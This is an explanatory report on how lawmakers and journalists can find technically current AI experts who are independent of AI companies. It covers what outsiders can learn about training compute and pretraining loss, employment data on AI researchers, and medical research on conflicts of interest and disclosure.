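# Where lawmakers and journalists find AI experts without ties to AI companies or their funders

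## Who understands current AI systems, and where they work

Few of the lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence, or the journalists who report on it, can judge the technology for themselves. They ask experts what a new system can do and how far to trust a company's account of it. Many of the people best able to answer work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others hold company grants, work for a government, or depend on donors who own shares in the same companies. The search for independent advice therefore begins with finding out who understands the current systems and who employs them.

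The shortage is acute in the US Congress. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Congress has much to decide about AI and few staff who know the subject. When the article appeared, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026. Proposals in Congress ranged from age checks for chatbot users to the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced models. Staff who handle such bills often start with no knowledge of AI. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that they come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

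Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, traced part of the problem to the American constitution. In a parliamentary system, civil servants in the ministries develop much of the policy. Congress has to write the laws itself, and its members and their staff are seldom close to the latest science. The companies are, and they offer salaries and shares that Congress could not match. Hammond gave the example of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use. It employs many people who understand chips, and its revenue depends on the rules for selling them abroad. The companies also lobby. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, though only part of the Google and Meta totals concerned AI.

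Lawmakers and the public hear from experts in a few ways, which differ in how much the audience can check. A witness at a committee hearing speaks on the record, under a known affiliation, and another witness can contradict the testimony. A private briefing leaves no such record, and Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks its own expertise. Some offices host technologists on secondments or fellowships, who may draft questions and comment on bills. Newspaper readers get the least information, only a sentence or two from an expert with a name and job title.

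### What it takes to be technically current

An expert is technically current if they can say what the newest AI systems can do and why, based on direct testing or sound evidence. This excludes a distinguished computer scientist whose knowledge stops at the models of two years ago, and a commentator who only repeats company announcements, however recent. Someone who has spent a week giving a model difficult programming tasks may know its abilities well but have no idea whether they came from more computing power, better data or a new training method. Knowing what a model can do is enough for a consumer warning, but a law that applies only to models above a certain size requires knowing why.

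Not every adviser has to meet this standard. Kosar thinks a congressional support office could do useful work with people who know much more about AI than the average legislator, even if no leading experts would take the job. The training programmes that Transformer describes also aim only to help staff recognise which questions to ask and which answers to doubt. That level of knowledge seems enough for most bills. But somebody has to answer the questions, and how well people outside the companies can do that depends on which facts they can access.

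Companies and researchers publish some of what is known about AI systems, and anyone can learn more by testing a public model, but some information is available only to people inside the companies.

Outsiders can learn a good deal from published work. Academics and companies publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and examine. Outsiders can use this material to run real experiments on how AI improves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. They found that better data had made training about 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes about 3.7 times. Their largest training runs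 used 10^19 arithmetic operations, while the legal thresholds for advanced models start at 10^25, a million times more. Only the companies can test whether the same proportions hold at that scale. The published recipes also leave out any methods the companies have kept secret.

Testing closes part of the gap because it is done on the commercial models themselves. METR, a donor-funded nonprofit, is an evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models or reviews their safety claims. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reported that public models' skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Outsiders can hardly get more current information about what the systems can do.

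Testers can learn only so much from the product on sale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company's safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that caps on use can leave a tester with too few runs for a statistically sound result. Companies can give evaluators more access than the product allows. With black-box access, an evaluator puts questions to the model and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the evaluator retrain it. Evaluators mostly get black-box access, with little technical information and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two of the better-known testers, had less than a week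 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The company keeps its training data, internal test results and unreleased models private. It also keeps private the computing power used for each model and the loss the model reached in training, both of which became subjects of public argument at the end of 2026.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a company's machines perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and the largest models need around 10^26 of them. Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe two such thresholds. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models above 10^25 operations,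 and a US framework on the spread of AI technology used 10^26. The EU's threshold was reasonable when the EU drafted the act. According to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, the first and longest stage of training then took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Epoch AI adds that this link has since weakened as developers have come to rely on later stages of training and on text that other models generate.

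Companies rarely say how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for his company's models had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's summary of the post, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of these had set new performance records.

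How a careful outsider goes wrong is easiest to see in one worked case. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable values the model uses for any one piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Anthropic publishes neither, so estimates have to rely on indirect signs such as prices, profit margins and the likely number of chips. Vladimir Nesov, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, explained his estimate for the Opus 4 series of Claude models in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread opened the day after Kaplan's post. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 78 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he lowered his assumptions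 to perhaps 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 27 trillion tokens and roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of his first estimate.

The revision is still guesswork. To get under Anthropic's upper bound, Nesov changed several assumptions at once, including the chips' number format and how fully they were used, and other combinations would also fit. Anthropic's bound covered "most" of a year's models, and it gave no figure for any one of them. Nesov noted that the very largest Claude models could therefore have used more.

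An error of this size can change whether a law applies to a model, since a rule that begins at 10^26 operations covers a model at 3 × 10^26 but not one at 7 × 10^25. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that relying on that threshold alone had already left one serious incident, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, outside the reach of regulation. Anthropic had earlier backed a Californian bill that used 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Forecasts of how many models a threshold will catch, such as Kumar and Manning's, have the same weakness wherever they have to rely on outside estimates for the leading companies. On LessWrong, backslashN also worried about international agreements,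 since several proposals would enforce limits on AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities turn out to need.

Nobody outside Anthropic can audit the number, and the company has a stake in it. A low figure makes its researchers look skilled, and it supports the company's argument that regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as at the size of single training runs. But McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', which counts somewhat against a self-serving motive. He also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures and only believes that it trains more efficiently than they do, so on this point an Anthropic scientist advising a legislature is, like everyone else, guessing about most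 of the industry.

The published estimates were too high, and testing could not have corrected them, because nobody can tell from a model's answers how many operations went into its training. An expert who was fully up to date on what Claude can do could still have told a committee that the model was on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

### Pretraining loss

The other case concerns how well a model learns in the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token. Loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in a long text that the model has not seen,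 takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at one quarter, it adds 1.39. A lower loss is better. Perplexity, another common term, is e raised to the power L, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

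To compute this for a commercial model, an outsider needs the probabilities from the base model, the version that exists before further training turns it into an assistant. The leading companies do not release those probabilities. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a first step towards safety limits that several companies might share. He acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which implies that even they, with all their expertise, had not had as clear a picture before.

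Two days later METR published an analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text, which OpenAI had taken from its own software code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and from February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token had been growing by about 2 per cent a year and is now growing at a rate of about 17 per cent a year.

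METR's report by Kinniment and colleagues came out on November 20, two days before OpenAI's release. METR could already tell from tests of public models that capabilities were improving rapidly. But it needed 13 numbers that OpenAI published, and could have withheld, to learn that the first stage of training at the company had changed pace, and when.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that public information largely explains the jump, without inside data. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people who follow the industry knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining in the years before. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog of delayed progress, and METR should have told its readers so. gw does not claim to be certain. The objection is a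 good one about the cause, which matters a great deal to a legislator because a one-off catch-up calls for less alarm than a lasting change of speed. It is weaker about the measurement, because the public clues had been available for months and fit the curve in hindsight but did not give its slope.

Outsiders can identify other problems with the data but cannot resolve them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to Radar Digital, METR's own range for the speed-up is four to ten times. Raschka, who welcomed the release as rare transparency,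 would like the same chart plotted against training compute. This would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but it would require both of the quantities that companies normally keep secret.

Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished system can do. Kaplan answered OpenAI with a post showing Anthropic's own curve. According to Radar Digital's report of the post, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anyone who tested these models would have seen which was better, but a lawmaker who had only the companies' loss figures would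 have ranked them wrongly.

Outsiders can do the whole calculation themselves for open-weight models. Ivanov did so in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* to estimate how much models gain from everything other than pretraining. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as for the best open-weight models overall (52 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and outsiders have no good way to check without the companies' data.

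A company can also show its data to an outside evaluator in confidence. METR assessed Anthropic this way in 2026, and most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that the company's progress on well-specified tasks had probably become about twice as fast. The public version left out most of the evidence, as the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) noted in the title of *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models with different trend lines and showed that the same points also fit a single jump followed by a milder acceleration. dprkay added that METR had permission to share almost none of the relevant data. This is an example of access dependence, in which an evaluator relies on a company for models or confidential information that the company can withhold. Such an evaluator can give a legislature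 technically current testimony from outside the company, but the legislature has to take the evaluator's word for it.

### What the employment figures show

Estimates of how many people could do such work, and who pays them, rely mainly on counts of academics. The best-known series, in Stanford University's annual AI Index, tracks where new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada go to work. According to the 2024 edition, about 71 per cent of 2022 graduates went into industry, 20 per cent into academia and around 1 per cent into government. In 2011, the shares for industry and academia were each a little over 40 per cent.

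These are shares of a growing total, so the academic share can fall even if just as many graduates stay in universities. If 40 of 100 graduates stay one year and 40 of 200 stay some years later, the share has halved but the number is the same. Something close to this seems to have happened. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a greater share of new PhDs was going to industry while the number entering academia each year had stayed relatively constant. "Industry" also includes banks, carmakers and hospital suppliers as well as the frontier AI companies, and a machine-learning specialist at an insurance firm may have no stake in how Congress regulates advanced models. The low share entering government is harder to discount. Only about one graduate in a hundred goes there, so few new specialists begin their careers where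 lawmakers could draw on them directly.

Professors who leave universities take years of experience with them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) counted 211 departures of AI faculty between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of those who left, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded startups. The total includes some professors who left only in part and kept ties to their university.

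Gofman and Jin studied how the departures affected students. After a typical (one standard deviation) increase in departures of tenured AI professors, students who graduated four to six years later founded nearly 5 per cent fewer AI companies, and the early funding of their companies fell by about 20 per cent. The effect was stronger when the professor worked on deep learning, the method behind today's systems, or came from a top-ten department. Departures of untenured staff had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin favour the explanation that students lost access to knowledge they could not easily find elsewhere. If so, the loss to public advice may also be larger than the figure of 211 suggests, because a committee would have wanted to hear from these professors. That is an inference from startups, though, as Gofman and Jin did not study advice. Professors who move to a company can also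 still testify, but they do so as its employees.

CSET found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market in the same period, though many people in the field had blamed companies for emptying the universities. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, spoke in 2017 of a "giant sucking sound". In the computer science departments CSET examined, student numbers tripled between 2011 and 2020, from 60,661 to 182,262, while faculty grew by 43 per cent and tenure-track faculty by only 27 per cent. CSET attributed this gap to universities not creating enough posts, as plenty of qualified people still wanted academic careers.

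The two findings can both be true. CSET was asking whether universities could find enough people to teach, and a department can fill a vacancy with a competent teacher and still have lost the one person who knew how the newest systems worked. CSET also had to use computer science as a stand-in for AI because it lacked better data. Its most useful number for the supply of advisers is its estimate, using data from late 2021, that American universities had at least 900 tenure-track professors able to supervise doctoral research in AI. CSET based the estimate on publications at leading AI conferences and treats it as a minimum. The 211 departures do not mean that a fifth of the profession has gone, because they accumulated over 15 years in a growing field and include people who only partly left.

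Nine hundred is a sizable pool for a legislature that might need a few dozen witnesses a year, but these counts don't show how many of the 900 meet the definition of technically current. The data on professors end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A specialist in robotics or medical imaging can supervise a doctorate in AI without having tested a recent language model, and a professor who does test one sees only the commercial product, as any customer would. Some of the 900 also hold company grants, which a count of employers doesn't include.

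The same counts leave out much of the work on the two cases above. Apart from METR's staff, the people who publicly explained the loss data or corrected the compute estimates were a textbook author, a newsletter writer, and a number of forum users, several of them pseudonymous. Some of their arguments were as good as any in the official documents. But a committee cannot summon gw or backslashN by name and ask who pays them, as it can with a professor or a METR researcher, and either user may be independent of the AI companies or work for one.

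## What counts as a tie, and whether ties change advice

A committee that finds out who pays an expert still has to decide whether the payment matters. People in medicine have argued about this for decades, because doctors and medical researchers have so many dealings with drug companies. In 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. The secondary interest is something else the professional may want, such as money.

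In 2009, the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, made a small but important change to this wording. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence. Under Thompson's version, someone might deny having a conflict by saying that their own judgement shows no such tendency. That defence doesn't work under the newer version, because a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when she hears a case against it, even if she then rules against the company.

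An AI expert's primary interest when advising a legislature or talking to a reporter is to give an accurate account. A salary from an AI company is a secondary interest, as is the wish for promotion or recognition, and none of these is wrong in itself. Most rules focus on money because, according to the National Academies chapter, it is easier to measure and regulate fairly than other interests, though no more corrupting. Many institutions don't define a conflict of interest at all. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined 54 manuals for writing medical guidelines that dealt with disclosure, and only 19 included a definition.

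### Bias, misconduct and strong opinions

Pointing out an expert's conflict describes their situation without accusing them of bias or misconduct. Bias is a slant in the judgement itself. An expert can be biased without having a conflict, or have a serious conflict and still give fair advice. If a gift has distorted an expert's judgement, that may be misconduct, such as a kickback or scientific fraud, and institutions need other procedures to deal with it.

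Experts often take concern about their ties as an accusation, and ask critics to judge their work instead of their finances. But the people who rely on the work usually can't judge it, or can do so only after the damage has occurred. They also can't establish an expert's motives, since that would take an intrusive investigation and probably yield no clear result. Most legislators are in this position with AI.

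Whether strong opinions count as a tie is more disputed. The National Academies appoint expert committees to advise the US government. Under their *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), a fixed public position was ordinarily "a potential source of bias but not a conflict of interest". It could become a conflict if the person also had a related duty, for example as president of a society that held the same position. The current version, *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2025), lets people with strong views serve if they remain open to changing their minds, and suggests adding members who disagree with them. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* similarly argues that a personal interest in the subject comes with being a researcher.

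Others define ties more broadly. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives a definition from Akl and colleagues (2022) that counts intellectual and personal interests as well as financial ones. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical studies, found only one study of whether non-financial interests change advice for its review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020). The study covered 12 breast cancer guidelines. Those with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the uncertainty range ran from slightly less likely to almost five times as likely. Radiologists may also earn money from screening, so the study can't separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their income.

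The narrower definition seems better suited to AI. Nearly everyone who understands the newest systems has a view on how dangerous they are, so a rule that treated views as conflicts would leave hardly anyone to ask. An expert's published work also usually shows their opinions but not their shareholdings.

### The kinds of tie

In the National Academies chapter, the severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely if the interest is valuable, the relationship is long or close, and the expert has a lot of discretion. The harm is greater if the advice affects many people and nobody reviews it. A tie can affect what an expert studies, says and leaves out, in ways that depend on the kind of tie.

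A **salary** from an AI company is usually the largest and closest tie. The employer decides what the employee works on and how much of it she may discuss. Her statements may all be true, and an audience that knows where she works can take that into account. Her omissions are harder to account for, because outsiders can't ask about an unflattering internal test if they don't know the company ran it.

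**Shares** give an expert a financial reason to overstate what a rule would cost or to play down a risk that might prompt one. An engineer may keep her job whatever Congress decides, but if a new law cuts her company's profits, her shares lose value. A professor who used to work for a company may still own its shares and gain from its success.

**Grants** probably have the most effect on which questions researchers study. If a company pays for research on how its model helps doctors, and for none on how it misleads them, the published work will favour the model even if the company never interferes with a paper. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the senior author of a Cochrane review of drug studies, and her colleagues listed other ways sponsors can influence research, including the design of a study,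 the analysis and the "spin" in its conclusions. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* cites studies in which researchers with conflicts were more likely to compare a treatment with something that would make it look good, or to finish a trial and never publish it. An AI researcher could similarly favour a sponsor by testing its new model against a rival's old one. The terms of the grant also matter. The National Academies do not count research support awarded on merit as a tie if the funder places no restrictions on the work or its publication.

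**Model access and computing credits** are not personal income. Credits might count as research support under the National Academies' policy, but its list of disqualifying relationships does not mention access to a company's products. Researchers can still depend heavily on this support, and someone who needs early access to the next model has a reason to phrase criticism gently. Medical researchers can depend on sponsors for data in a similar way. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 company-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. In only one trial, academic authors entered the data into the study database without the involvement of the sponsor or a contractor.

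**A hoped-for job** leaves the least evidence. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that of 107 physicians who advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drug approvals, 66 later received payments from drug companies. Of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs, 15 later worked or consulted for the industry. These numbers don't show that anyone voted with a reward in mind. By 2007, 94 per cent of American physicians had some financial tie to industry, according to The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), so companies would probably have paid many of the 66 anyway. An AI researcher who hopes for a company job would be most likely to leave out a criticism, and readers can't tell that it is missing.

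**A donor's holdings** can tie an expert to an AI company through her employer. A nonprofit researcher may own no AI shares herself but be paid by a donor who does. The donor can then influence which projects go ahead, and staff may hesitate to criticise a company that the donor partly owns. Patient groups that take money from drug companies are a rough parallel. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked the patient and consumer representatives at 234 FDA committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group with drug-company funding, and at 11 per cent, at least one was active in a group funded by the maker of the drug under review. The representatives often did not disclose these affiliations, and even when they did, the FDA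 had no system for telling the public who funded the group. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

**State employment** protects an expert from company money but makes them dependent on the government, which can choose which systems its scientists test, hold back their findings or abolish their posts. A minister may prefer reassuring results when courting investment from AI companies, or alarming ones when seeking new powers. The National Academies let employees of a study's sponsor serve on its committee only if they bring unique expertise or perspective, take no part in related policy decisions and do not compromise the committee's independence. Scientists at government laboratories often meet these conditions, but senior officials in policy roles do not.

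### Borderline cases

A small company award that a professor received ten years ago doesn't count under the 2025 policy, which excludes people only for current relationships and asks them to disclose those of the past five years. That seems right because the award is old, but its small size wouldn't be a good reason to ignore it. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied the influence of business on science, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the outcomes of company-funded studies tend to match the funder's interests, however large or small the financial relationship is. He wanted disclosure to cover at least three years. If the award led to consulting work that still continues, the professor has a current tie.

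An adviser who owns an index fund almost certainly owns small stakes in several AI companies. The same policy exempts diversified funds and any single asset worth less than $15,000. If she has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 5 per cent of its money in one AI company, her stake is $5,000, and a 10 per cent fall in the company's share price would cost her $500. That is very unlikely to change her testimony. The exemption makes less sense for a fund that holds only AI and chip companies, because a law that hurt the industry would lower the value of the whole fund.

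A researcher who has applied for a job at the company she is assessing has a clear conflict. The National Academies' 2003 policy counted a pending application, even an informal one, as a current interest, but not the mere possibility of applying one day. Akl and colleagues' definition covers any "expected interest" that creates a significant risk, so it might also cover a researcher who has privately decided to apply next month. Counting the mere possibility of applying would be unworkable in AI, where most new North American PhDs go into industry.

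The hardest case is the critic who makes a living from criticism, through books, talks or a newsletter. The 2025 policy disqualifies someone for a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably", and a critic's book sales would rarely meet that test. Under the definition, though, she has a conflict if changing her mind would reduce her income, because that creates a risk to her judgement. The same applies to a commentator whose audience pays for optimism. A critic who serves as an expert witness for someone suing an AI company is a simpler case because the policy covers such work, paid or unpaid, for anyone with a financial interest in the outcome.

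### What the medical evidence shows

Researchers have measured the effect of company money on medical studies many times. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers, which compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

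The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), so sloppy methods do not explain the gap. But their conclusions agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as the other studies' did. This suggests that some of the bias enters when authors interpret their findings, and some perhaps earlier, when they choose the question. A less worrying explanation for the gap is that companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Bero called the evidence "definitive", which is stronger than Cochrane's own grades of moderate quality for the finding on results and low quality for the finding on conclusions.

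*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern in more recent trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials with only industry funding and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

Legislators and reporters mostly want advice, and the evidence that ties change advice is thinner. Cochrane's 2020 review combined studies of medical guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews, and found that documents by people with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a product (range 1.09 to 1.44). The ratio was by far the largest for opinion pieces, the closest of these to a newspaper quotation, but that result could be due to chance (2.62, range 0.91 to 7.55). Fifteen of the 21 studies may also have compared unlike documents, such as articles about different drugs.

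Votes on FDA committees allow a fairer comparison, because people with and without ties answer the same question after hearing the same evidence. Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, read the transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Recusals were rare, at about 1 per cent of attendances. The voting analysis used 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a specific drug. To compare individuals, Lurie and colleagues excluded unanimous votes and meetings without conflicts, which left 23 meetings.

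| Voters' tie | Meetings compared | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to voters without that tie | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affected company | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
| A competitor of the drug's maker | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| The drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |

The middle row is odd, since people with money from a competitor would be expected to judge the drug more harshly. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people with ties to any company may be friendlier to industry in general. They also note that 11 meetings were too few to conclude much about ties to the maker itself, and that the FDA may already have screened out the worst of those ties. Excluding voters with any conflict would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the result at any of them.

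*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a larger study, found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings over 15 years. Members with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had odds of voting for the drug about 1.5 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. The New York Times reported these results as probabilities of a favourable vote: 52 per cent for members overall, 63 per cent for those with an interest only in the maker, and 84 per cent for the advisory board members. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors were not significantly more favourable than members without ties. These results don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because companies may invite people onto their boards who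 already like their drugs, but that distinction hardly matters to a legislature choosing a witness.

It is less clear how often ties decide an outcome. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reported on research that found little practical effect on decisions, which fits the unchanged results in Lurie and colleagues' study. Lurie and colleagues also cite a counterexample from 2005, outside their sample, when a committee considered three painkillers. Voters who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour, compared with 56 per cent for voters without conflicts. Without the conflicted voters, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. A committee's size gives it some protection, because a dozen other votes usually outweigh one slanted vote, but a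 reporter who quotes a single expert has no such protection.

Experts' assurances that their ties don't influence them are not much help either. In a survey of cancer doctors described by The New York Times, 5 per cent thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues.

Some of this should carry over to AI. A sponsor can shape a study of a language model in much the same ways as a study of a drug, and the large effect of advisory boards is a reason to ask AI experts about close, continuing roles as well as sums of money. AI research may leave more room for influence. The National Academies chapter links the risk to discretion, and a tester who chooses her own tasks and scoring has more discretion than a doctor following a standard trial protocol.

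The FDA numbers do not apply directly to advice on AI. An FDA committee votes on one product and knows which answer its maker wants, whereas a legislature asks open questions on which AI companies don't all want the same answer. A company might gain if lawmakers hear that its models are harmless, or that they are so powerful that only large firms should build them. Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about people with ties to several companies is also risky to apply here. Ties to rivals may cancel out when the question is whose drug to approve, but not when it is whether to regulate the whole industry, because the rivals may well agree on that.

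### Whether disclosure helps

The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the audience about a tie without removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure. It works only if the audience can tell how far to discount the advice and if disclosing the tie does not make the advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions in an experiment with jars of coins.

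Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants were students who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. Two other groups earned more if the estimator guessed high, and a note under the suggestion disclosed this to the estimator in only one of those groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

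| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may inflate their advice to compensate for the discounting they expect from the estimator, or may feel freer to mislead somebody who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments. The estimators did not discount biased advice as much as they should have. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was far too high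 or too low. Their answers shifted towards the figure even when a note warned them that someone was trying to push them that way.

Later experiments found better results from disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and the audience learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when the audience could punish bad advice, and Sah when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt's advisers, for example, knew the true value within a narrow range and often gave a figure outside it, so feedback showed they had lied. Real experts with conflicts mostly believe what they say, and nobody can prove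 that they don't.

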